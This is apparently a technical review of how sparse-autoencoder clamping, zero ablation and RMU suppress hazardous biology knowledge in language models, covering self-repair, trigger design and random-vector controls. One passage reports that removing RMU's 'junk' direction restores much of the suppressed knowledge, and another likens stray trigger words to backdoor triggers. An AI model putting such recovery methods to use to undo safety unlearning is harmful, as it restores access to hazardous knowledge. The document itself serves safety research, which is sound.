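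Accuracy changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. The right answer is likely to have a large lead on questions that pass the 24-order filter, so the filter may strengthen the margin effect by selecting the questions on which zeroing looks weakest.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found small effects of this kind in an image classifier. Suppressing a selected feature everywhere in the image lowered the logit of the correct aircraft by 0.098 and its lead by 0.113, averaged over eight features, but changed no predictions. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the selected features clearly contributed to the prediction. These losses were tiny, so the result doesn't show that zeroing can hide a loss of several logits.

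Zeroing a single feature usually has a small effect in language models too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroed individual features from a top 50 in nine models and found mean effects of 0.016 to 0.11 nats per prediction with standard SAEs. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a change of 0.11 nats multiplies or divides a probability by about 1.12. Excluding the 1–4% of features most aligned with the main direction in which activations vary lowered the range to 0.005 to 0.025 nats. Effects of this size would not change an answer that leads the alternatives by several logits.

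### The largest test of zeroing single features

Cho and colleagues published the most extensive study of zero ablation in July 2026. They looked at features that respond to a single word or its variants, because the correct meaning of such a feature is easy to check. They covered 3.9 million features in six models, using three families of SAE: Gemma Scope and an older set for GPT-2; LlamaScope; and community BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest activations in each batch.

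The ablation tests subtracted the feature's contribution, f_i v_i, from the residual stream wherever the feature was active, which preserves the reconstruction error. The change in the logit of the feature's own word was then measured over 4,096 passages of 128 tokens. The controls for each feature were randomly chosen features from the same SAE with similar activation strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, zeroing the feature lowered the logit significantly more than zeroing the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

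| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Features whose word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
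| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues call these features causally necessary, meaning only that zeroing them does measurable harm. In most rows, the typical harm is a few thousandths of a logit.

Llama's median loss is by far the highest, yet nearly all the words' ranks stayed within a factor of two of the original, with some allowance for words near the top. Cho and colleagues measured rank with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation. They applied it at the same layer as the edit, before any later layer had run, so self-repair by later layers can't explain the result. Either the rest of the activation still carried the word, as Cho and colleagues believe, or the word's lead over other words was so large that the loss barely changed its rank.

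Their comparison of sparsity levels gives mixed support to the leftover explanation. On layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, they tested TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Zeroing one feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100. This smaller drop would be expected if more active features share the same information. But in JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope, the drop stayed near 0.04 whether 14 or 95 features were active.

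The effect of zeroing a feature also depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average loss was 0.020 logits in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Most of the clamping experiments on gemma-2-2b-it edit layer 3, where zeroing a feature has little direct effect on the output. Early edits disturbed the following layers more, but this does not necessarily favour a particular wrong answer.

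The effect of zeroing a word's feature can depend on the choice of SAE. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. If zeroing a feature fails in one SAE, that is therefore a poor guide to the result in another.

These results don't measure knowledge, since a feature that responds to "triangle" may be needed to predict that word again while the model's knowledge of geometry lies elsewhere. The study does show that zeroing a feature usually has a real but small effect, which fits both the leftover explanation and the margin explanation.

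### An apparent success at zero

An informal test on gemma-2-2b seems to contradict the claim that zeroing is too weak. In three separate runs, the experimenters zeroed one feature related to Harry Potter in layer 3, 20 or 25. They had the model continue prompts that hinted at the books, and GPT-4 graded how much familiarity with the books the continuations revealed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell from 0.177 to about 0.01 in all three runs.

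The model's loss on ordinary web text also rose from 2.44 to between 2.77 and 2.93, far more than one would expect from zeroing a feature that is inactive on most web pages. The test spliced the SAE into the model, which normally discards ε, but didn't include a run with the SAE in place and nothing zeroed. The drop in familiarity was almost the same at all three layers, which is what general damage to the model would produce.

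If the effect was real, the margin explanation could account for it. To mention Dumbledore in free text, a model has to rank his name above many other plausible continuations, often by a small margin that a modest edit could reverse. Zeroing is much less likely to change the answer to a multiple-choice question that the model reliably gets right. The test as it stands supports neither explanation.

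### Other token positions and later layers

After an edit, attention can still move information from unedited tokens to other positions. In the aircraft study, suppressing a feature only at the location where it was strongest did almost nothing, while suppressing it everywhere had the small effect described above. The experimenters concluded that the evidence was spread over several features and locations.

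Later layers can also add the same fact again. Studies of factual recall often describe successive layers as gradually adding recalled facts to the residual stream, and in both models that Farrell and colleagues tested, many layers ran after the edit. For example, a later layer that responds to the name of a bacterium might supply a fact about it even if an earlier biology feature is set to zero. This is plausible, but the clamping experiments don't isolate the effect.

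A negative clamp edits the same tokens at the same layer as zeroing, so other tokens and layers can still contribute to the answer. Those contributions can explain why zeroing is weak, but to explain why clamping works, we must also assume that the negative vector outweighs them.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components compensate for a part that an experimenter has removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) and to text from the whole training distribution. The effect was widespread but noisy, and rarely complete. Some of the repair came from a small set of neurons that normally erase the output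 of earlier components and do so less after an ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components oppose the signal all the time, rather than reacting to damage, so removing the signal leaves them nothing to oppose. To test this, they gave four models factual statements to judge as true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that supported the correct verdict, then changed those neurons' values in steps. On their scale, +1 is the neuron's normal value and −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict.

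Of 81 later components tested, 68 responded roughly linearly between +1 and −1, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Even at −1, where the two main neurons held the values for the opposite answer, much of the lead for the correct verdict remained. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the combined lead on true and false statements fell from 9.50 logits to 4.38.

We can compare zeroing and clamping on the same scale, although Ahmad and colleagues didn't test SAE features. Suppose a feature has the value f on one text and 0 on a matching text about something else. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1, and clamping it to −c is a dose of −1 − 2c/f. For f = 10 and c = 20, the clamping dose is −5. In their experiments, the opposing components' response levelled off at doses beyond −1.

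That levelling off could explain the advantage of a negative value. For example, if later layers undo 80% of any shift, up to a maximum of 8 units, zeroing a feature at 10 leaves a net shift of 2. Clamping it to −20 shifts the activation by 30 and leaves 22, so an edit three times as large has eleven times the effect. Without the limit, the later layers would undo 80% of both edits, and clamping would have only three times the effect of zeroing. The explanation depends on such a limit, which researchers have not yet measured for biology features.

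Related evidence comes from experiments on whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the outputs of neighbouring layers. When they removed a layer's output from the residual stream, the next layer could switch from opposing that output to partly restoring it, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such a large edit puts the model in an unusual state, and that other self-repair mechanisms may be responsible.

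Patrawala and colleagues also conjecture that steering needs extreme values because it has to exceed what the next layer can correct. In their tests, the correction started to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's output. But the next layer corrects some directions almost completely, so it would also largely remove a negative vector that clamping adds along one of them.

### How to separate leftover signal from a hidden margin

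The two worked examples can both apply to the same question. Suppose the leftover along v_i is 5.8, the right answer leads by 8 logits after zeroing, and each unit along v_i is worth 0.5 logits. The leftover accounts for 2.9 of the 8 logits. A clamp at −5.8 removes it, but the answer still leads by 5.1 logits and has a probability of 0.994. Lowering the clamp from −5.8 to −16 cancels this remaining lead, which comes from support elsewhere.

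A direct test would be to set the feature to −R_i on each token, which leaves nothing along v_i, and compare the result with ordinary ablation. If this changes the answer, the leftover signal along v_i was sustaining it. If the answer changes only when the clamp is much lower, removing that signal isn't enough. Zeroing a whole group of related features would test whether the remaining support comes from their components in directions other than v_i.

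Results across many questions would be more informative than one curve. For each question, an experimenter could record the clamp value at which the answer flips, the leftover R_i on the relevant tokens, and the lead before any edit. If leftover signal keeps the answer unchanged, questions with a larger R_i should need a more negative clamp even when their leads are equal. If the lead keeps it unchanged, questions with larger leads should need a more negative clamp, and zeroing alone should flip the answers that the model only just gets right.

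The experimenter should also plot the correct answer's lead in logits as the feature is moved from its normal value through zero to negative values. A steady decline would mean that setting the feature to zero had reduced the lead, but not enough to change accuracy. If the lead stayed flat until the feature went below zero, that would rule out a simple margin effect and suggest a threshold in how later layers respond.

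## What the encoder contributes and what the decoder contributes

A clamp has two parts that an experimenter can change separately. The encoder determines where the clamp changes the residual stream, and the decoder vector determines what it adds there. If negative clamping works mainly because biology features detect biology text well, almost any large vector should work in place of the decoder vector. If it works because later layers respond to that particular vector, a different one should suppress much less knowledge.

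Both parts are visible in a general form of the edit:

h' = h − t a w

Here t is 1 on tokens where a trigger fires and 0 elsewhere, a is the length of the edit, and w is a unit vector. An ordinary clamp takes all three from one feature, so t is 1 where f_i is positive, a is f_i + c, and w is v_i. But the trigger can come from one feature and the vector from another.

### Keeping the trigger and replacing the vector

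Farrell and colleagues considered whether the encoder is only a classifier for the unwanted subject, and the written vector merely pushes the model's activations out of distribution. The idea came from Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge suppressed by RMU by removing one direction from the trained model's activations. They suggested that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then adding a large vector that overwrites the existing activations.

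To test this for clamping, Farrell and colleagues kept the original encoder and changed the vector. They paired each selected biology feature with a randomly chosen feature from the same SAE, and clamped the random feature to a large negative value whenever the biology feature was active.

On gemma-2-2b-it, using the ten top-ranked features, the random vectors suppressed substantially less knowledge than the real decoder vectors and increased loss on web text more. Farrell and colleagues took this as evidence that the specific decoder vectors contribute a great deal. On gemma-2b-it, the random vectors suppressed as much knowledge as the real ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the direction may matter less for that model and SAE.

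Both versions of the clamp fire on the same tokens, so the higher loss on gemma-2-2b-it must come from the random vectors. These vectors did more damage to ordinary prediction but less to the biology answers. If general disruption were the whole mechanism, they should also have suppressed more answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the few web tokens that activate biology features may not behave like WMDP-Bio questions.

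Besides changing the direction, the swap usually leaves the biology feature's own contribution, f_i v_i, in place, whereas an ordinary clamp removes it. The random partner is almost always inactive, since only about 59 of 16,000 features are active on a token, so clamping it only adds −c w. With f_i = 10 and c = 100, the ordinary clamp moves the residual stream by 110 along −v_i, while the swapped clamp moves it by 100 in an unrelated direction.

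In gemma-2b-it, the swapped clamp left the whole biology contribution in place, along with any leftover signal in the same direction, and still suppressed as many answers. So at the clamp values tested, suppression in that model didn't require cancelling a leftover signal.

The total length of the edit may differ too. If n features are active on a token and each pair of their decoder vectors has cosine r, clamping them all to −c writes a vector of length

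c √(n + n(n − 1) r)

Biology features probably resemble one another more than randomly chosen features do. With ten active features and c = 50, a pairwise cosine of 0.3 gives a vector of length about 304, while a cosine of 0.02 gives about 172. These cosines are illustrative, but they show that the same clamp value can produce a much shorter vector after the swap. The shorter vector could partly explain the weaker suppression on gemma-2-2b-it, but not the higher loss.

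Farrell and colleagues didn't report the opposite swap, in which unrelated features trigger the biology vectors. Their earlier control with randomly chosen active features changed both the trigger and the vector, so it can't show which one mattered.

### Why the two models may disagree

The two runs differed in almost every respect, so their conflicting results have no single obvious cause.

| | Random vectors suppressed less | Random vectors suppressed as much |
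|---|---|---|
| Model | gemma-2-2b-it | gemma-2b-it |
| Layer | 3 of 26 | 9 of 18 |
| SAE | Gemma Scope, trained on the base model | Trained by the team on the chat model |
| Active features per token | About 59 | About 20 |
| Feature selection | Frequency on the forget and retain sets | Attribution, then trial clamps |
| Features used | Top 10 | Those that caused no errors on unrelated MMLU questions |

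Feature selection is a plausible cause. For gemma-2b-it, the attribution step left out tokens such as option letters, colons and line breaks, and the trial clamps were used to remove features that harmed performance on unrelated questions. The remaining features are therefore likely to be active on words that matter for the answer and inactive on unrelated questions. If they are that selective, adding almost any large vector when they activate could spoil the answer without much damage elsewhere.

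The features for gemma-2-2b-it were not tested this way. Farrell and colleagues chose them because they were common in biosecurity papers and rare in WikiText, so they may often be active on words that have little to do with the answer. A vector added at those words would have to work by changing how later layers process the subject as a whole, and its direction could matter more.

Attribution tends to select features whose decoder vectors support the right answer, as estimated from the gradient. This also makes it more surprising that replacing those vectors made no difference in gemma-2b-it. The gradient only estimates the effect of small changes, so a large clamp can have a different effect.

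Depth could also matter, and so could the normal size of the residual stream, which determines how large a given clamp is relative to it. Running the swap on gemma-2-2b-it with features chosen by attribution would separate the effect of feature selection from the other differences. Repeating the swap with several random draws would also help, because Farrell and colleagues don't report how much the result varied between sets of random partners.

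### Biology features that trigger a refusal feature

Khoriaty and colleagues provide a second test, although they designed it to reduce side effects. They used the base model gemma-2-2b with a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE at layer 7.

Clamp Prime is the ordinary negative clamp with a slightly raised threshold. Refusal Clamp sets one other feature, whose label relates to refusal, to a large negative value when any biology feature exceeds the threshold. GPT-4o generated that label for Neuronpedia, a public feature database. The best setting used ten biology features, a threshold of 0.05 and a clamp value of −500.

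| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.586 | 0.571 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 |
| Clamp Prime, 5 features at −300 | 0.299 | 0.552 |
| Refusal Clamp, one feature at −500 | 0.272 | 0.535 |

These accuracies cover all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, without the 24-order filter, so guessing would give about 0.25. Refusal Clamp brings accuracy close to that level without clamping any of the biology features.

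More refusals are unlikely to explain the drop. If the feature's label is right, setting the feature to a negative value should make refusals less likely. The model is also a base model without chat training, and the evaluation compares the probabilities it gives to the four options, so it cannot decline to answer.

The result implies that the written direction doesn't have to represent biology, although Khoriaty and colleagues don't interpret it this way. With a good trigger, one very large vector along an apparently unrelated direction can be enough to suppress the knowledge. This agrees with the swap on gemma-2b-it but is harder to reconcile with the swap on gemma-2-2b-it, which shares an architecture and an SAE family with the model used here. One possible explanation is that direction matters at moderate lengths but stops mattering when the vector is long enough to overwhelm everything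 else. Clamping several unrelated features at −50, −100 and −500 would test this explanation and show whether this refusal feature is unusual.

Khoriaty and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in a score they call alignment. It first measures how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives:

R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

with R capped at 1. Alignment is then R on MMLU multiplied by 1 − R on WMDP-Bio. Refusal Clamp scores 0.823, RMU 0.807 and Clamp Prime 0.796. The published values of R on MMLU are slightly lower than the published accuracies imply, but recalculating them leaves the ranking unchanged.

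The lead over RMU comes entirely from WMDP-Bio. Khoriaty and colleagues report that RMU kept all of the model's MMLU accuracy while both clamps lost some, even though they claim fewer side effects than RMU. Their results also don't include the original clamp, so we can't tell from them how much the changes improved on it.

Khoriaty and colleagues' reason for the higher threshold, that exact zeros are rare, is also muddled. They report that at most 19% of features ever reached zero over the whole dataset, but elsewhere they say that features are rarely "exactly non-zero". In a working SAE, nearly every feature should reach zero constantly. Khoriaty and colleagues may have confused zero with non-zero, or measured the encoder's values before the function σ sets most of them to zero. If the SAE was behaving normally, raising the threshold to 0.05 probably changed little, because JumpReLU already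 removes small positive activations.

### A trigger that reads the whole text

Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, shows how much a better trigger can achieve. The original clamp acts on each token separately, so a single word such as "mutation" in a history question is enough to set it off. The newer method turns the clamp on or off once per text, depending on the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. In the main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of that share across WikiText passages, so about 5% of those passages would set off the clamp.

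Using a share instead of a count lets the threshold carry over to new kinds of text. The team compared distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With shares, WikiText was fairly close to MMLU (0.38) and far from WMDP-Bio (0.90). With raw counts, it was far from MMLU (0.88) and closer to WMDP-Bio (0.41). A raw count depends heavily on text length, so it is a poor indicator of the subject.

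The method lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 29.64%, compared with 59.22% for the original clamp and 50.00% for RMU. It kept 99.34% of the MMLU answers, losing about two questions out of 305, while the original clamp lost about three at its best setting. The large difference between the two clamps on WMDP-Bio therefore comes from how strongly each could clamp before MMLU accuracy fell below 99%. Muhamed and colleagues chose each method's best setting by its accuracy on the benchmark itself, so the three methods' figures are somewhat optimistic.

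The method uses different features from the original clamp as well as a different trigger, and the better features alone account for the 8% average gain under the token-by-token clamp. When Muhamed and colleagues compared the two triggers using their own features, the token-by-token clamp removed the biology answers at strengths above 100 but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With the text-level trigger, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% and the suppression was as strong or stronger. The new trigger therefore seems to help mostly by allowing clamps that would otherwise do too much damage to other knowledge.

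This comparison of triggers changes two things at once. The text-level method acts on fewer texts, but in those texts it clamps every token instead of only those where a feature is active. Acting on fewer texts can't by itself increase suppression, because every text that passes the threshold already contained tokens that the original clamp would have edited. Any extra suppression at the same strength must come from editing more tokens. That could have a large effect, because attention can then no longer draw on unedited biology text. Muhamed and colleagues don't report a run that uses the text-level trigger but edits only the tokens where a feature is active.

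The threshold sweep shows the usual trade-off of a classifier. Percentiles above 95 protected MMLU accuracy but missed more biosecurity questions, while percentiles below 90 caught more of those questions but reduced general knowledge.

In another test, they chose features without a forget or retain set. They searched Neuronpedia for "Biology", took the 20 most relevant features, and clamped them whenever more than a fixed share of tokens activated at least one of them. With the best threshold, 60%, this version also outperformed RMU and the original clamp. They found the threshold by trying nine values on the benchmark, so the test still relied on some data, but it shows that features chosen only by their labels can together recognise biosecurity questions well.

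To see how far a pure classifier would account for these results, we assume that the model guesses whenever the trigger fires and is otherwise unchanged. Accuracy then falls from A to A − p(A − 0.25), where p is the share of questions on which the trigger fires. Solving for p gives the following rates, which are inferred, not measured.

| Method | Implied trigger rate on WMDP-Bio | Implied trigger rate on MMLU |
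|---|---|---|
| Clamp Prime | 86% | 6% |
| Refusal Clamp | 94% | 11% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 94% | 1% |

These are all believable rates for a subject classifier, so the accuracies could arise even if the written vector did nothing specific to biology. It may still have a specific effect, but Muhamed and colleagues always wrote along the decoder vectors of the selected features, so their experiments don't show whether those vectors mattered. Recording how often the trigger fires would test the calculation. If it fires on 94% of the biosecurity questions and accuracy on those questions is 25%, the model is behaving as if it were guessing.

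### Features that detect and features that write

A feature's encoder can be a good detector even when its decoder vector has little effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides a way to measure the difference between input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which mainly influence the tokens it produces.

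Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector favours most under the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the experimenters amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," by ten times the largest activation found on the prompt. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

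P = (1 − r / |V|) p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without the change.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer 22 feature whose decoder vector promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength led the model to write fluent sentences about hair.

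Arad and colleagues measured 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, but there were exceptions even in early layers, such as a layer 3 feature for forms of "have" with an input score of 0.91 and an output score of 0.13.

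Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. On the steering benchmark AxBench, excluding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These scores are about 1.9 and 1.2 times those from the team's own run without the filter. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of two to three times because it uses the scores AxBench originally published as the baseline.

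Most clamps on Gemma 2 edit layer 3 or layer 7, where the features are mainly input features. Farrell et al. and Muhamed et al. also chose the features they clamped largely by their activations, which selects for good triggers. Even the label on the refusal feature used by Khoriaty et al. may describe its encoder better than its decoder, because such labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature.

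In the swap experiments, the decoder vector's direction mattered at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it but not at layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, although the output scores might suggest that the vector matters least in early layers. These results may not conflict, because the output score measures whether a vector promotes certain tokens. A vector written at layer 3 can instead change how the 22 following layers process the text, which could ruin an answer without promoting any particular word. Arad and colleagues also tested only amplification, so their scores don't show what a negative value would do.

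Later work supports the view that a feature's activation is a poor guide to what its vector does. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank features by how differently they activate on desired and undesired outputs. They built sets of 100 features from the 50 highest-ranked and 50 chosen at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100.

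Liu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the model's activations and compared its direction with the features' vectors. High-ranked features tended to be more similar to it, but some low-ranked features were also very similar, which they attribute to feature splitting. They then added features whose vectors resembled those of top-ranked features. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the success rate at reducing toxic text from 71.3% to 75.5% for one ranking method, but by only about half a point for a method that ranks features by activation frequency. This evidence is modest. It also comes from steering towards a behaviour, which requires the right direction, and suppression may not require such an accurate one.

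### SAEs with random encoders or decoders

The swap experiments replace a decoder vector after training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained SAEs with one part kept at or near its random starting values. In the first kind, the decoder vectors were frozen. In the second, the encoder's directions were frozen, but the activation thresholds and the decoder could learn. In the third, the decoder vectors could move as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

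They tested these SAEs on reconstruction, on probing (predicting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature) and on causal editing. For the editing test, they took a fact such as Paris being in France, replaced selected feature values for Paris with those for a city in another country, and checked whether the model then placed Paris in that country. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. The table shows the results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

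| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They suggest that when decoder directions stay near random, the encoder mainly selects a useful sparse combination from a rich random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. If this were true of ordinary SAEs, a single biology feature could activate reliably even though its decoder vector was nearly arbitrary, and replacing that vector would do little harm, as was the case on gemma-2b-it.

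The results for SAEs with a fully random encoder or decoder support that idea less than the headline comparison does. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it leaves all the other facts intact but never changes the target. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, the one with a random encoder 0.14 above it, and the one with a random decoder only 0.05 above it. By this measure, learned decoder vectors matter more for editing facts than a learned encoder does. Part of the drop in scores may come from poor reconstruction, because the test writes the SAE's output back into the model. At layer 19, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

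The SAE that matched full training was also only partly random, because training could still change its vectors substantially. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that direction. Training can point this component anywhere within the perpendicular space, so the vector could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction that the model uses. When Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of 0.95, which leaves a perpendicular component of only 0.31, the causal editing score fell slightly, to 0.68.

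Their interpretability test is relevant to clamping because features are chosen by their labels. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second one used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. These predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder was kept near its random start. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 70%. The test measures only when a feature is active, so a feature with a convincing biology label may still have a decoder vector that has little to do with how the model represents biology.

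In a test on artificial data, SAEs also fit the activations much better than they recovered the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some concepts much more common than others. SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them for the most common concepts. Specialist biology is rare in ordinary training text, so its decoder vectors may be among the less accurate. The artificial concepts appeared independently of one another, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

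None of these experiments involved unlearning or negative values, and editing a fact requires more of the written vector than suppression does. An edit that places Paris in Japan has to make the model give Japan as the country and leave other facts about Paris unchanged, while suppression only has to lower the correct answer to a four-option question below one of the others. This may be why a random decoder nearly failed at editing facts at layer 12, while random vectors suppressed biology answers on gemma-2b-it as well as the real ones did.

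## The explanation that clamping disrupts the network

On gemma-2b-it, random vectors suppressed biology answers as effectively as the features' own decoder vectors did. One possible explanation is that clamping disrupts the network. The encoder would detect the biology text, the clamp would add a large vector unlike anything the later layers received in training, and those layers would then process the text badly. The vector's direction would hardly matter. This idea comes from research on RMU, the fine-tuning method that drives activations on hazardous text towards one large random vector.

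### What RMU does inside a model

In 2024, Arditi and Chughtai examined a published RMU model in an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They compared Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with a version that Li and colleagues had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity.

From layer 8, where the RMU loss applies, the two models' activations differed dramatically on hazardous prompts. The length of the activation also jumped at that layer. The RMU model's output was incoherent. Asked about drug resistance in influenza, it repeatedly wrote "The" between blank lines. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with a large "junk" vector in hazardous contexts and does nothing elsewhere.

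When Arditi and Chughtai removed the junk direction, the model wrote coherent sentences again. It also regained about 71% of the performance it had lost on WMDP-Bio and about 45% of what it had lost on the cybersecurity part. But its answers still differed from the original model's. On the influenza question, it fluently denied a fact that the original model had stated. Arditi and Chughtai divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, which disappears with the junk, and a deeper part, which remains. They suspected that RMU had made neurons that used to help with hazardous questions produce junk instead, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

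Clamping can cause only the shallow part of the disruption, because it doesn't change the weights and the later layers work as they did before. If disruption explains why clamping suppresses knowledge, the injected vector must account for nearly all of the suppression. A clamp's only other effect is to remove the feature's contribution, which zeroing also does.

### Why one fixed vector makes answers unreliable

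Dang and colleagues developed a theory of why RMU works. They assume that it succeeds completely, so that every token of a hazardous text has the same activation at the chosen layer, apart from a small random error ε:

h = s u + ε

As before, s is RMU's scaling coefficient and u its random direction. Let g stand for all the later layers and W for the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. For small ε,

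logits ≈ W g(s u) + W J ε

where J describes how the output of g changes with small changes to its input. The term W g(s u) is the same for every hazardous prompt, and W J ε is noise, so the logits contain almost no information about the question. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less confident and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

The assumption implies a loss of information but not a loss of confidence. The later layers could turn s u into logits that strongly favour one token, and the model would then give the same confident answer to every question. The Zephyr model that kept writing "The" behaved a little like this, and so did gemma-2b-it when it favoured option A after RMU.

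To test whether RMU lowers a model's confidence, Dang and colleagues gave WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions to Zephyr-7B and its RMU version, and recorded the largest logit for each of 30 generated tokens. The RMU model's largest logits were generally lower and less spread out. This evidence is indirect because probabilities depend on the gaps between logits, so lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

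They also measured how strongly a fixed noise vector ξ disturbs a network:

sensitivity = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

Sensitivity fell with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so early layers are easier to disrupt. This fits the disruption explanation, because most clamps on Gemma 2 act on early layers.

The vector's length also has to be large compared with the activation's. With s fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B but not at layers 11 to 31, where activations on the forget set were longer than 6.5. Dang and colleagues then set the target length to a multiple of each activation's own length, which made unlearning effective at most layers. At layer 7, a multiple of five reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy from the original model's 63.7% to 23.7%, while ordinary RMU reduced it to 28.8%.

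### Random pushes and stray trigger words

In a later paper, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that small random pushes raise a model's loss whatever it is predicting. Let L be the loss as a function of the activation. For a random push r with mean zero and variance μ in each dimension, the average loss is

E[L(h + r)] ≈ L(h) + (μ/2) Tr(∇²L)

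The slope's effect on the loss averages to zero, because random pushes go downhill as often as uphill. That leaves only the effect of the curvature, which raises the average loss if the loss curves upwards around h, as they assume.

A clamp always pushes the same way, so the slope doesn't drop out. For an edit of length m along −v_i,

L(h − m v_i) ≈ L(h) − m (v_i · ∇L) + (m²/2) v_iᵀ (∇²L) v_i

The slope term depends on whether this particular direction supports the right answer, and it grows in proportion to m. The curvature term is closer to general disruption and grows with m², so disruption should outweigh the effect of direction as edits get longer. The approximation holds only for short edits, so it can't be used to predict the clamp value at which this would happen.

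In the same paper, Dang and colleagues replaced a wrong option in unrelated MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biosecurity forget set. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 19.0%, and it fell further with larger values of s. They compare the word to the trigger in a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain word appears. A single word can also trigger a token-by-token clamp and disrupt the model's answer to an unrelated question.

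To fix this, they added a little random noise to the retain-set activations during training, so that the model would learn to tolerate such disturbances. For RMU, this recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. The training hardly changed accuracy on WMDP, so a model can become more tolerant of stray trigger words and still fail the hazardous questions.

### Collapsing activations and shifting them

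The analogy between RMU and clamping is seriously limited because RMU replaces each activation with nearly the same vector, while a clamp adds a vector to the activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, make the difference precise by splitting RMU's forget loss. For N tokens with activations z_1 to z_N and mean z̄,

(1/N) Σ ‖z_j − s u‖² = ‖z̄ − s u‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖z_j − z̄‖²

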